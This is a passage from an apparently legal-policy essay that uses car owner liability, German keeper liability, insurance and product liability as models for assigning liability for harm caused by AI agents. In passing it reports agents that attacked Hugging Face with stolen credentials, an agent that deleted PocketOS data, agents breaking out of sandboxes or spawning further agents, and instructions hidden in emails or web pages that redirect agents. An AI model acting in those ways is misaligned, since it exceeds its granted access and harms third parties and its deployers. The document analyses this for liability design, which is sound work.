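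Florida later accepted much of what Loomis had thought absurd. In 1953 its court held a car-rental business liable for an accident caused by a customer's wife, even though the rental agreement did not provide for her to drive. The next year it held the customer liable too. The business and the customer had each handed the car to someone else, so the victim could sue both.

### Dollar limits

California adopted its permission statute in 1929. The current rule, in section 17150 of the Vehicle Code, is worded very similarly to New York's, but section 17151 caps what the owner owes. Florida's legislature added caps in 1999 for individuals who lend their cars. Those caps now appear in the Florida Statutes under *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024).

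| | Injury to one person | Injuries to several people | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York owner | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| California owner | $15,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Florida individual owner | $100,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 |

A Florida owner may owe up to another $500,000 for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, if the driver has less than $500,000 of insurance. In both states the caps do not apply to the owner's own negligence, such as knowingly lending a car to someone who is drunk.

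California last changed its caps in 1967. They are now half the state's minimum insurance for injuries and a third of the minimum for property damage. A separate statute limits what parents owe for a child's deliberate wrongs, and the legislature did tie that limit to prices. California Courts (2025) calculated that it had grown from $25,000 in 1995 to $56,400 in July 2025. If the legislature had adjusted the $15,000 car cap the same way since 1995, the cap would now be about $34,000.

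Even Florida's higher limits may cover only a small part of a victim's losses. In January 2015, Kyle Lambert, 21, was driving his father's car when he hit a motorcyclist, Bruce Emerson, and left him quadriplegic. The jury assigned three-quarters of the fault to the son. After deductions, the judgment was $18.9 million, but the father owed only $600,000, about 3 percent.

Emerson tried to get around the cap by suing Lambert's mother, who was the car's main user and had let Kyle take it that evening. The jury found that she had borrowed the car from her husband, and the trial judge made her liable for the full $18.9 million. In *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023), Justice Couriel of the Florida Supreme Court rejected this claim. He wrote that the doctrine was meant to stop a car's true owner from escaping responsibility, and that the true owner was already liable. Caps give victims a strong reason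 to look for a second owner, and one would be easy to find for an AI agent that several companies have helped to supply.

### Rented and leased cars

Permission statutes were a particular problem for leasing companies, which own cars for years while other people drive them. By the early 2000s, victims had won multimillion-dollar verdicts against these companies. Several large ones stopped leasing cars in New York and some other states where an owner's liability had no limit.

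The leasing companies' withdrawal shows that the rule affected supply, but not that it was inefficient, since strict liability should shrink an activity that does more harm than good. However, a leased car is probably no more dangerous than the same car bought with a loan, and New York's statute exempts lenders who hold only a security interest. The rule therefore penalised one way of paying for a car without giving drivers an obvious reason to drive better.

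The federal Graves Amendment became law in August 2005 and is now in the U.S. Code as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. It stops states from holding a rental or leasing business liable merely because it owns the car, provided the business was not negligent and did not commit a crime. States can still require the business to meet insurance standards. The law firm Carlton Fields notes that the Florida Supreme Court decided in 2011 that the amendment overrode Florida's owner-liability doctrine.

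The exemption has lasted. Auto Rental News (2010) describes how a coalition of rental companies, trade associations and vehicle manufacturers defeated Congressman Bruce Braley's attempt to repeal it.

More recent evidence comes from car-sharing platforms such as Turo, which let people rent out their own cars. Under a 2010 California law, a platform took on all of a car owner's liability, without the cap that limited what the owner would owe. Turo says it has paid more than $4 million since 2020 to settle such claims, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 2361* (2026). Turo complained that its liability was unpredictable but kept operating in the state, so unlimited liability does not always drive a company away.

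It is harder to tell whether the liability made anyone safer. Turo requires annual inspections and generally refuses to list cars over 12 years old or with 130,000 miles, but it might have done this without the liability, to please its customers. California's insurance department did not collect figures on accidents involving shared cars, so legislators could not check.

They still changed the law. The bill originally let platforms limit their liability to the old caps for owners, and the committee suggested tripling the caps for injury. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2361* (2026), the version signed on 27 September 2026 requires a platform to accept liability of at least $250,000 for injury to one person, $500,000 for injury to several people and $100,000 for property damage. A platform can accept more, but it has little reason to. It remains fully liable for its own acts and omissions.

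### Who owns a rented model?

A permission statute suits a business that uses AI agents better than the family purpose doctrine does, because it doesn't require a household, a family member or a theory about recreation. It also covers an agent that acts outside its task, since the owner is liable for use "in the business of such owner or otherwise".

A statute would need to define "owner". Legislatures have seldom relied on legal title alone. Michigan's 1909 act included anyone with exclusive use of a car for more than 30 days. In New York, the owner of a car bought on credit is the buyer, not the seller who can repossess it. These definitions identify the person with lasting control over who uses the car.

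By that standard, a business that downloads a published model and runs it on its own computers is the owner of its copy. A business that rents access to a model is harder to classify. The business chooses the agent's task and permissions and decides when to run it, but the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can watch, alter or stop it. A car-rental company gives up most of that control when it rents out a car.

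The developer also supplies the agent's ability to decide what to do. In that respect, renting an agent is more like hiring a car with a chauffeur. The company that employs a chauffeur is liable for his careless driving on the job, so it would make sense for a statute to treat both the developer and the deployer as owners of a hosted agent.

The developer and the deployer should not be liable for exactly the same things. If a deployer tells an agent to flood a competitor with false complaints, the deployer is like the careless driver and the developer is more like the rental company. Making the developer pay in that case would raise Ramakrishnan's objection about misuse. If the deployer gives a sensible instruction and the agent sends false complaints anyway, the developer supplied the part that failed. The victim should then be able to collect from either company, and the two companies could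 divide the cost between themselves.

Legislators would also have to decide whether an employer owns an agent that an employee installs without telling anyone. Under wording like Michigan's, which covered "consent or knowledge", a company would be liable if it knew its employees were using the agent and did nothing. A company that did not know would be more like Thomas, although it might still be liable for its employee's own negligence.

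### An agent that exceeds its instructions

Permission in these statutes must mean permission to use the car, not approval of the particular act that caused the harm. Few owners give a borrower permission to drive through a red light, so a statute that required approval of the act would almost never apply. For an AI agent, the equivalent is permission for the agent to run.

That distinction matters in the Hugging Face attack because the agents used stolen credentials, which OpenAI had not given them. OpenAI might escape liability if it were liable only for harm done with access it had granted. But a car's owner still has to pay when a borrower loses control and drives through a farmer's fence, even though the borrower had no permission to be in the field. OpenAI had similarly permitted the agents to run, and they did the damage while running.

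Under this approach, a deployer's instructions to its agent would not excuse it from liability, just as the father's orders did not in *Hawkins*. The deployer should also be liable when technical limits fail. If it were excused whenever an agent broke out of its sandbox, it would never have to pay for the most dangerous failures. A good limit would still save the deployer money by preventing some of the harm.

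This is strict, but the deployer can stop the agent at any time. If the deployer tries to stop it and it keeps running, the deployer has withdrawn permission in the ordinary sense. The agent is a little like a stolen car, except that the victim has no thief to sue. If the agent is hosted, its developer should remain liable, since the developer controls the servers.

If a criminal steals a deployer's password and starts an agent, the deployer has not permitted that use, and the victim would have to prove that the deployer's security was careless. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. In that case, the deployer has started the agent and chosen to let it read messages from strangers. It would be reasonable to treat permission as continuing, because otherwise deployers would have less reason to protect their agents from such attacks.

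If legislators copied a permission statute word for word for AI agents, it would still leave one large gap. New York's rule covers harm "resulting from negligence in the use or operation" of a vehicle. The same wording would cover harm caused by a person's careless instruction to an agent. If no person was careless, a court would again have to decide whether an agent's own conduct can count as negligent.

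The statute could settle this with a test of whether the conduct would have been wrongful if an employee had done it. Legislators should not copy the word "legally" from the New York law that Brandeis quoted, which applied to a person "legally using" a car with permission. The current version omits the word. In a law about AI agents, a deployer might use it to argue that it owed nothing whenever its agent committed a crime.

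### Agents that start other agents

When an agent starts other agents, its deployer resembles the owner in *Camp* whose friend lends the carriage to a stranger. Loomis thought it absurd to extend the owner's liability that far, because the owner had no say in the later loans. A deployer usually has more control, since it can prevent its agent from starting others, limit how many it starts, and see the new agents on its bill.

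The deployer should therefore be liable for every agent that runs on its account, even if it approved only the first. If Loomis's reading applied, each new agent would be under the control of the agent that started it, and the victim would have nobody to sue.

The result would be different if the agent hired another business's agent. Suppose a company's agent asks a travel agency's agent to book a hotel, and the agency's agent steals another guest's card details to pay for it. The travel agency is the owner of that agent because it put the agent to work and can restrict it.

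When agents cause harm by working together, it will sometimes be impossible to separate one agent's actions from another's. New York's statute already covers a similar case, in which one vehicle tows another. Whoever operates either vehicle counts as operating both, and a victim can recover the whole loss from either owner. Legislators could apply the same rule to agents, which would give each business a reason to check whose agents its own agents deal with.

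### An exemption for model providers

AI developers might ask for their own version of the Graves Amendment. They could argue that they rent out a general tool, cannot supervise every customer and would withdraw from the market if they had to pay for every accident. Leasing companies did withdraw from some states, so legislators would have to take that threat seriously.

But leasing is a poor comparison in the most important respect, because a developer's training strongly affects how well its agent behaves for every customer, while a lessor can do little to improve a lessee's driving. An exemption like the Graves Amendment would leave the developer liable only for negligence, which is hardest to prove when the complaint is about training.

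Deployers would then be the only owners who had to pay without proof that they themselves were careless, and small deployers have little power to make a developer improve its training.

The exemption makes more sense for a cloud company that rents computers to a deployer without choosing the model or the task. Like a car-rental company, it supplies equipment and has little influence over how well someone else's agent behaves. The exemption could also apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer monitor or switch off the copies. However, exempting the developer would remove a reason to be cautious about publishing the weights.

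If developers of hosted agents won an exemption, Florida's treatment of long leases would be a better model than the Graves Amendment. Florida exempts a lessor only while the car has specified insurance, such as $100,000 per injured person and $300,000 per accident. A similar condition would give developers a reason to refuse uninsured deployers, and victims would have a policy to claim against. It would improve how developers train their models only if insurers could tell which models were safer and charged less to cover them. The exemption could also be limited to liability as an owner, which would leave product liability in place, including any claims created by the AI LEAD Act.

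### Why low caps weaken the rule

A liability cap makes a wealthy owner behave like one of Shavell's judgment-proof injurers. Suppose a deployer's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing someone outside the business a $1 million loss. Better monitoring would cost $2,000 a year and halve the risk, preventing $5,000 a year in expected losses. The table applies limits from the car laws to this agent.

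| Limit on the deployer's liability | Expected payment without monitoring | Expected payment with monitoring | Saving | Worth $2,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (California owner) | $150 | $75 | $75 | No |
| $250,000 (California platform) | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 | No |
| $600,000 (Florida individual, at most) | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| None (New York) | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | Yes |

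Under the California owner's cap, the deployer would not spend even $100 on monitoring. Property damage limits would weaken the incentive to monitor even more, which matters because agents are more likely to destroy records than to injure someone. Caps have less effect on the incentive to prevent small losses, because a deployer with a $15,000 cap would still pay in full if its agent wasted $500 of a supplier's money.

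Supporters of a cap usually argue that it makes insurance affordable and protects people from being ruined because they lent someone a car. The driver also remains liable for damages above the cap, at least in principle. Emerson had an $18.9 million judgment against Kyle Lambert, though Lambert may have been able to pay little of it. An AI agent cannot owe anything, so unless the victim can also sue the developer, capping the deployer's liability limits how much compensation the victim can get.

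Florida caps the liability of an individual who lends a car, but not that of a business that uses its vehicles commercially in the ordinary course of its work. The same distinction would suit AI agents. A legislature could limit what a household owes for its shopping agent, while leaving a company that replaces its staff with agents fully liable. The household limit would need to rise with prices, or inflation would eventually make it worth as little as California's.

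## Keeper liability and compulsory car insurance

Under the American owner-liability statutes, the victim still had to prove that the driver was negligent. Germany's motor vehicle law of 3 May 1909 instead made a car's keeper pay for the harm the car caused, even if the keeper and the driver had both been careful. The law survives, much amended, as the Road Traffic Act, to which Germany added rules for automated cars in 2017 (Magnus 2020).

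### The German keeper

The keeper is the person who runs a vehicle for their own account, which roughly means paying its running costs, benefiting from it and deciding how to use it. The keeper is usually the owner, but Learn Driving Theory, a study site for the German driving test, gives leasing as an exception, where the leasing company owns the car and the customer is its keeper. German law therefore avoids the problem that drove leasing companies out of New York.

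Section 7 of Germany's *Road Traffic Act* (trans. Flügel, 2021) makes the keeper liable if the vehicle's operation kills or injures someone or damages their property. The victim does not need to show that the driver did anything wrong, because the keeper is liable for having put a dangerous machine on the road. Prussia's railway law of 1838 was based on much the same idea.

Courts read "operation" broadly. In a decision translated by the University of Texas School of Law, Germany's highest civil court held that a vehicle standing on the carriageway can still be in operation, whether the driver stopped for a break or the vehicle broke down.

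| Accident | New York owner | German keeper |
|---|---|---|
| A borrower drives carelessly | Liable | Liable |
| A tyre bursts although nobody was careless | Not liable | Liable |
| A hired chauffeur drives carelessly on a joyride | Liable only if the owner permitted the use | Liable |
| A thief takes a locked car and drives carelessly | Not liable | Not liable |

A keeper can escape liability by proving force majeure, which German courts limit to exceptional external events that even great care could not have prevented. A brake failure does not count. A thief or joyrider is liable instead of the keeper, unless the keeper's carelessness made the taking possible. This exception does not apply when the keeper hired the driver or handed over the car, so it would not have protected Jason Beck's parents.

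The Act limits the keeper's liability for one accident to €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. If the claims exceed a limit, each victim receives a proportionate share. The limits don't apply to claims under ordinary negligence law. The driver is also liable under the Act, unless they show that the accident was not their fault.

Section 7 does not cover people who were helping to operate the vehicle, or most goods it was carrying. It provides compensation only for death, injury and property damage, so a shopkeeper who loses a day's trade because a crash blocked the street cannot claim under it.

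### Cars without drivers

In 2017 Germany let drivers hand control to automated systems, and in 2021 it passed a law on vehicles that need no driver within an approved area, according to the Library of Congress (2021). Legislators did not need a new theory of liability for these cars, because the keeper's liability had never depended on the driver's fault and could continue without a driver. They doubled the liability limits, to €10 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage. They also removed the exemption for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, but only while such a vehicle is driving itself.

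The May 2026 text of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires a driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off and approve unusual manoeuvres. The keeper must maintain the car's systems and make sure somebody does the supervisor's job. The maker must assess the car's risks and show regulators that it is secure against attack.

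The keeper must also record data whenever there is an accident, a near miss or an intervention by the supervisor. The data include the software version and any commands sent to the car from outside. The maker has to build the car so that the keeper can comply, and a victim can demand the data needed for a claim. A similar rule would help the victims of AI agents.

Germany is even stricter about tests. A company testing a driverless car on public roads needs a permit, and a qualified supervisor must be on site and watch the car constantly. According to Bonta, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had far less supervision.

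### The American route through insurance

American legislatures mostly kept the negligence rule and tried to ensure that negligent drivers could pay. Massachusetts was the first state to make car insurance compulsory, starting in 1927. Other states preferred financial responsibility laws, which required drivers to show that they could pay for an accident, through insurance or other means. Many of these laws applied only after a driver had had an accident, so they did not ensure that the first victim would be paid.

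A plan published by a Columbia University research council in 1932 went further (Ranney 2022, *Exploring the Fault Lines*). It would have made car owners liable without fault for medical bills and lost income, but not for pain and suffering, much as employers were under workers' compensation. A bill based on the plan failed in New York in 1938, and no other state legislature considered one. Ranney thinks the main obstacle was that car owners, unlike employers, could not pass the cost on to customers.

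That objection is weak when applied to businesses that use AI agents. A travel agency whose agents sometimes book the wrong hotel can add the expected cost of those mistakes to its prices. Competitors whose agents make fewer mistakes can charge less.

States returned to the idea in a different form in the 1970s. Massachusetts adopted a no-fault plan in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. Under these plans, injured drivers claimed from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash, and could sue the other driver only if their injuries were serious enough or their medical bills high enough. Some other states added no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits.

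The name "no-fault" is confusing, because keeper liability doesn't require fault either, but the two have nearly opposite effects on incentives. Keeper liability makes the person who runs the car pay for harm to others. A no-fault plan moves much of that cost to the victim's insurer, so a dangerous driver may pay less for hurting people than they would under a negligence rule.

No-fault plans did not save money, although they were meant to do so by keeping small cases out of court. Research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, found that injury costs were 12 percent higher in no-fault states than in other states in 1987 and 73 percent higher in 2004 (Insurance Journal, 2010). RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes this mostly to rapidly rising medical costs. An AI agent that deletes files causes no medical bills, so this history is weak evidence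 of what a no-fault plan for agents would cost. The effect of no-fault on how carefully people drive is more relevant.

### Does insurance make drivers careless?

An insured driver has less to lose from an accident and may therefore take less care, which economists call moral hazard. The effect may be weak among drivers because an accident could also kill them.

Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested this with records from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. They used the introduction of compulsory insurance as a natural experiment, since it led some drivers to buy policies for reasons unrelated to how they drove. A simple comparison would have been misleading, because dangerous roads might lead more people to buy insurance. They also adjusted for lasting differences between states,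 nationwide changes from year to year, and factors such as income and unemployment.

The working-paper version, Cohen and Dehejia (2003), gives these estimates:

| Change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Uninsured drivers fall by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent |
| One percentage point fewer uninsured drivers | About 2 percent more traffic deaths |
| No-fault limits on lawsuits | About 6 percent more traffic deaths |

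The first two rows imply that compulsory insurance should have raised deaths by about 5 percent. But Cohen and Dehejia found no clear change when they measured its effect on deaths directly. Their explanation is that newly insured drivers became less careful while those who stayed uninsured, now illegally, became more careful. That is possible, but the study had no data on how individual drivers behaved.

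The figures for uninsured drivers are also indirect. They come from comparing injury claims involving uninsured drivers with claims involving insured ones, so they could be wrong if the two groups have accidents at different rates.

The result for no-fault plans is a little more convincing. Most states that adopted one made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. Deaths also rose more where the limits on lawsuits were stricter, as one would expect if liability encourages care. However, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when they used only the four years around each change in the law. They attribute the loss of significance to having much less data.

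Other studies disagree about whether no-fault laws increase deaths. Cohen and Dehejia report that a 1982 study by Elisabeth Landes found that they did, but that Paul Zador and Adrian Lund found the opposite when they repeated her analysis with more years of data. Two other studies found no significant effect. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, allowed for the possibility that accident rates had influenced which states adopted no-fault, and also found more deaths under no-fault. The economist David Loughran compared 16 states in the early 1970s and found no significant link.

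The amount of coverage may matter as well as the number of drivers covered. *On the Road Again* found that states raising their minimum insurance requirements between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher death rates afterwards, other things equal. But those states may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

Based on these studies, insurance and limits on liability are likely to make people somewhat less careful, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Compulsory insurance also compensated people whom a poor driver could never have paid, so the studies don't show that it was a mistake. The effect on care could be stronger with AI agents, because a careless driver may die in the crash, while a business whose agent wipes a stranger's records risks little beyond its reputation if an insurer pays the damages.

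### How insurers can encourage care

Insurers lose money when their customers are careless, so they have a reason to discourage carelessness. They can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay the first part of each loss (the deductible), or refuse to cover anyone who doesn't take certain precautions.

In the example from the discussion of liability caps, a deployer's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. Monitoring would cost $2,000 and halve the risk. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

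| Policy | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring, before paying for it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same premium for everyone, no deductible | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Same premium for everyone, $100,000 deductible | $10,000 | $9,500 | $500 |
| Premium based on monitoring, no deductible | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

In the second row, the premium is $9,000 and the deployer expects to pay another $1,000 a year in deductibles, or $500 with monitoring. Saving $500 doesn't justify spending $2,000 on monitoring. Only the third policy would lead the deployer to monitor the agent. A deductible works better against frequent small losses, such as those from an agent that keeps ordering the wrong parts. An insurer could also get the deployer to monitor the agent by making monitoring a condition of cover, but it would have to check that the deployer complied.

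Quebec adopted a pure no-fault system for traffic injuries in 1978, with premiums that took little account of how people drove. In 1992 its public insurer began charging more to drivers with traffic offences on their records. Georges Dionne and colleagues (2011) estimated that this cut offences by about 15 percent. The estimate covers offences, not accidents, but it suggests that premiums can influence behaviour even when drivers cannot be sued.

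### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Risk-based premiums encourage whoever buys the policy to take care. With a self-driving car, that is usually the owner, who can maintain the car but cannot rewrite its software. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 deals with this in two stages. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, even without proof that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the car's maker.

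Owners keep some responsibility under the Act. An insurer can refuse to pay for an owner's own injuries if they resulted from forbidden software changes, or if they happened because a safety-critical update was missing and the owner knew, or should have known, that it was.

For AI agents, the main advantage of this arrangement is that the insurer, rather than the business using the agent, would pursue the developer. A corner shop could not afford to investigate a large AI company's training methods, but an insurer that had paid 200 similar claims could compare the incidents and hire experts, and would have enough money at stake to justify the cost. Because the insurer takes over the victim's rights against the developer, a contract between the shop and the developer would not necessarily block the claim.

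The weakness is in the second stage, where the insurer can recover from the maker only if the maker would have been liable to the victim. The insurer may therefore still have to prove a defect or carelessness. If it can't, the owner's premiums will cover the loss and the maker will pay nothing.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more direct pressure on the company behind the software. Before a car can legally drive itself, a company must register as its authorised self-driving entity. This will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must show that it is financially sound and can keep the car to the standard the Act requires, which is at least that of careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation.

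Under the 2024 Act, the insurer still compensates victims first, but a company that can change the software must answer for its behaviour throughout the car's life. A legislature could similarly require every hosted AI agent to have a named developer responsible for fixing it.

### Who would keep an AI agent?

Under the German test, the deployer would usually be the keeper, because it runs the agent for its own benefit, pays for its use and decides what it does. The developer's ownership of the model would not matter, just as a leasing company's ownership of the car does not. OpenAI would have been the keeper of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it was running them for its own research.

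Under keeper liability, courts would not have to decide whether an AI agent can be careless, as they would under any rule based on a driver's or employee's negligence. If an agent unforeseeably broke into a hospital's records, the hospital could claim from the deployer, provided the law counted the intrusion as damage.

The difficult part is deciding what counts as damage. Copying Germany's list would leave out many of the losses agents cause, and it is doubtful whether deleted data count as damaged property. But a rule that covered every financial loss would be far too broad. Nobody should have to pay compensation because their agent negotiated a good price or found a cheaper supplier, even though the seller or the old supplier loses money. A workable statute would have to list the harms it covered, such as destroyed data, break-ins and payments made without authority.

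Germany's exclusion of people who help to operate the vehicle would also be useful. PocketOS was running the agent that deleted its data, so it would have been the keeper and could not have claimed against itself. Its customers could have claimed if the statute covered their losses, but PocketOS would have had to rely on its contracts or on the liability of the companies that supplied the agent.

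If the deployer were the only keeper, its insurer could demand narrower permissions or better monitoring. But the insurer could influence training only by charging less for safer models or recovering money from developers.

### The European Parliament's proposal

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law that came close to keeper liability for AI. The law would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, with force majeure as the main defence, and required them to carry insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they showed that the harm was not their fault.

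The Parliament tried to cover both kinds of control. A "frontend operator" had some control over the risk of running the system and benefited from running it. A "backend operator" continuously defined the technology's features and provided data and essential support. For a hosted AI agent, the deployer would normally be the frontend operator and the developer the backend operator. A victim could have claimed the full amount from either, although the backend operator would have been exempt where product liability law already applied to it.

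The proposal capped strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain serious economic losses, well below Germany's limits for self-driving cars. It also relied on an official list of high-risk systems, which would suit a delivery robot better than a general-purpose agent, whose risk depends on its task.

The Commission did not adopt the plan. In 2022 it proposed a weaker directive that kept fault-based liability but would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation. It withdrew that proposal in 2025, after the EU updated its product liability rules. EU countries can still make operators strictly liable under their own laws, but there is no common European rule for operators.

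### Can insurers price an agent's mistakes?

Car insurers have decades of accident records, but insurers covering AI agents have only a few years of claims, mostly involving models that businesses have since replaced.

An insurer can learn little about a deployer's risk from its past claims alone. An agent with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious loss each year has about a 95 percent chance of going five years without one. If better monitoring halves the annual risk, that chance rises only to about 98 percent, so the insurer could hardly tell a deployer with better monitoring from one without it.

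An insurer could learn a lot about a model's risk by covering many deployers who use it. Suppose it covers 10,000 deployers of the same model, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious loss in a year. It would see about 100 losses a year, compared with about 50 for a model that was twice as safe. That difference is clear enough to justify charging less for the safer model, which would give deployers a reason to prefer it. Insurance could therefore give developers an incentive to improve alignment even if the law made only deployers liable. But the developer might replace the model within months, before the insurer had a full year of data, and the insurer would then have to start again or rely on tests.

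Shared models also create a risk that car insurers rarely face. One flaw in a popular model could affect all its users in the same week, whereas one driver's mistake doesn't make thousands of others crash. If 10,000 deployers of one model each paid a premium of $10,000, the insurer would collect $100 million. A flaw that caused 500 of them to lose $1 million each would cost the insurer $500 million.

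Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses for businesses' general liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

By contrast, a few specialist companies now offer cover for AI. Armilla, which arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market, launched a policy in 2025 for losses caused when an AI system performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot that becomes less accurate, but may not cover a rare failure within the expected error rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and independent testing. This could give businesses the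 kind of outside inspection that elevator owners got from their insurers, though the tests will be useful only if they predict how agents behave in real work.

If a large company's insurance policy excludes its AI agents, the company must pay for their mistakes itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. A small firm with few assets may take the risk and leave its victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, but if no insurer would sell the firm a policy, the requirement would in effect ban it from using agents. A legislature could start by requiring modest cover for agents that can make payments or change other people's data, and raise the amount as insurers gain experience.

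## From the car's owner to its maker

Outside Germany, the rules on owners did little for someone hurt because a car's wheel broke. In New York, neither the driver nor the owner owed anything, because nobody had driven carelessly. The obvious company to sue was the one that had built the car, but for most of the nineteenth century a rule called privity usually made a careless maker liable only to the customer who had bought directly from it.

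### A wheel with crumbling spokes

Lawyers traced the rule to *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English case about a mail coach that broke down. The man who had contracted to provide the coach owed nothing to a man injured on it who was not a party to the contract. New York courts made an exception for products likely to injure anyone who used them. They first applied it to a mislabelled poison, and later to a badly built scaffold and a restaurant's exploding coffee urn.

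Judge Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, extended it to cars. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer. He was driving at eight miles an hour when a wheel collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, which had supplied it with 80,000 wheels, none of which had proved defective before. Buick had not tested this one, though a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood.

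Privity would have limited Buick's duty to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. Cardozo thought this absurd. He held that a maker must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger "life and limb" when badly made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. Chief Judge Bartlett dissented because he thought this went further than any earlier decision of the court.

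MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. Cardozo's reasoning also concerned physical danger, so it would not have helped a business that lost its records.

Under the decision, Buick could not rely on Imperial's good reputation, because it was responsible for the finished car and had to run simple tests on the parts. By the same reasoning, a company that builds an agent, such as a coding tool, on someone else's model should test that model. But a simple test can find rotten wood more easily than a failure that occurs once in a million commands. Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could have sued Imperial. Later courts allowed claims against makers of defective parts, and a model developer would often be in Imperial's position.

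### Strict liability and its retreat

In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Most of the California judges let her win by inferring negligence from the accident, as courts had done with elevators. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the company liable even if it had been careful, partly because a maker can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

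Other judges gradually accepted his view. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a new Plymouth's steering failed while the buyer's wife was driving. New Jersey's highest court let her recover from both Chrysler and the dealer, despite a standard contract term meant to prevent this. Three years later, in a case about a home power tool, Traynor wrote the decision that made strict product liability the law in California. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, endorsed the rule in 1965, and most states adopted it.

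Strict liability worked well for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle or a rotten wheel, because a court could compare the item with what the maker had meant to produce. It was harder to apply when a car matched its design and the victim claimed that the design itself was unsafe. Many courts therefore returned to a standard close to negligence for design defects, and in 1998 the American Law Institute recommended requiring victims to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

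Owners remained liable after makers became liable too. A crash can involve both a careless driver and a defective car, so a victim may have claims against the driver, the owner and the maker. A jury then has to divide the fault among them.

### Dividing the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

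McGee had settled with the victims and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury still found him 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the total losses the jury found, which divide as follows:

| | Total loss | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
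| Benavides's family | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Both | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla does not have to cover McGee's 67 percent. The victims keep whatever he agreed to pay in the settlement. If McGee had borrowed the car, its owner would presumably have been liable for his share, up to Florida's caps, and Tesla would still have owed its 33 percent.

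The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it lacked a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that these features were not standard in 2019. It adds that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator, and that braking for objects beside the road can cause collisions when the car reacts to something harmless. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, the case went to trial only on strict-liability theories. Yet much of the argument was about what a reasonable carmaker would have done.

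The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also warns that companies will stop adding safety features if each one leads juries to ask why there weren't more. That worry is reasonable for automatic braking but less convincing for the driver camera, because a system that steers for the driver may tempt people to look away.

Paying only a third of the loss gives a maker too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a camera costs $50 per car and would prevent $120 in expected losses. A maker that pays 33 percent saves only $40, so it leaves the camera out unless customers will pay for it. But in Tesla's case, the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla was liable for nearly twice the victims' whole loss.

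Tesla may not have to pay the full $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the losses. The Washington Legal Foundation wants no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to that share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

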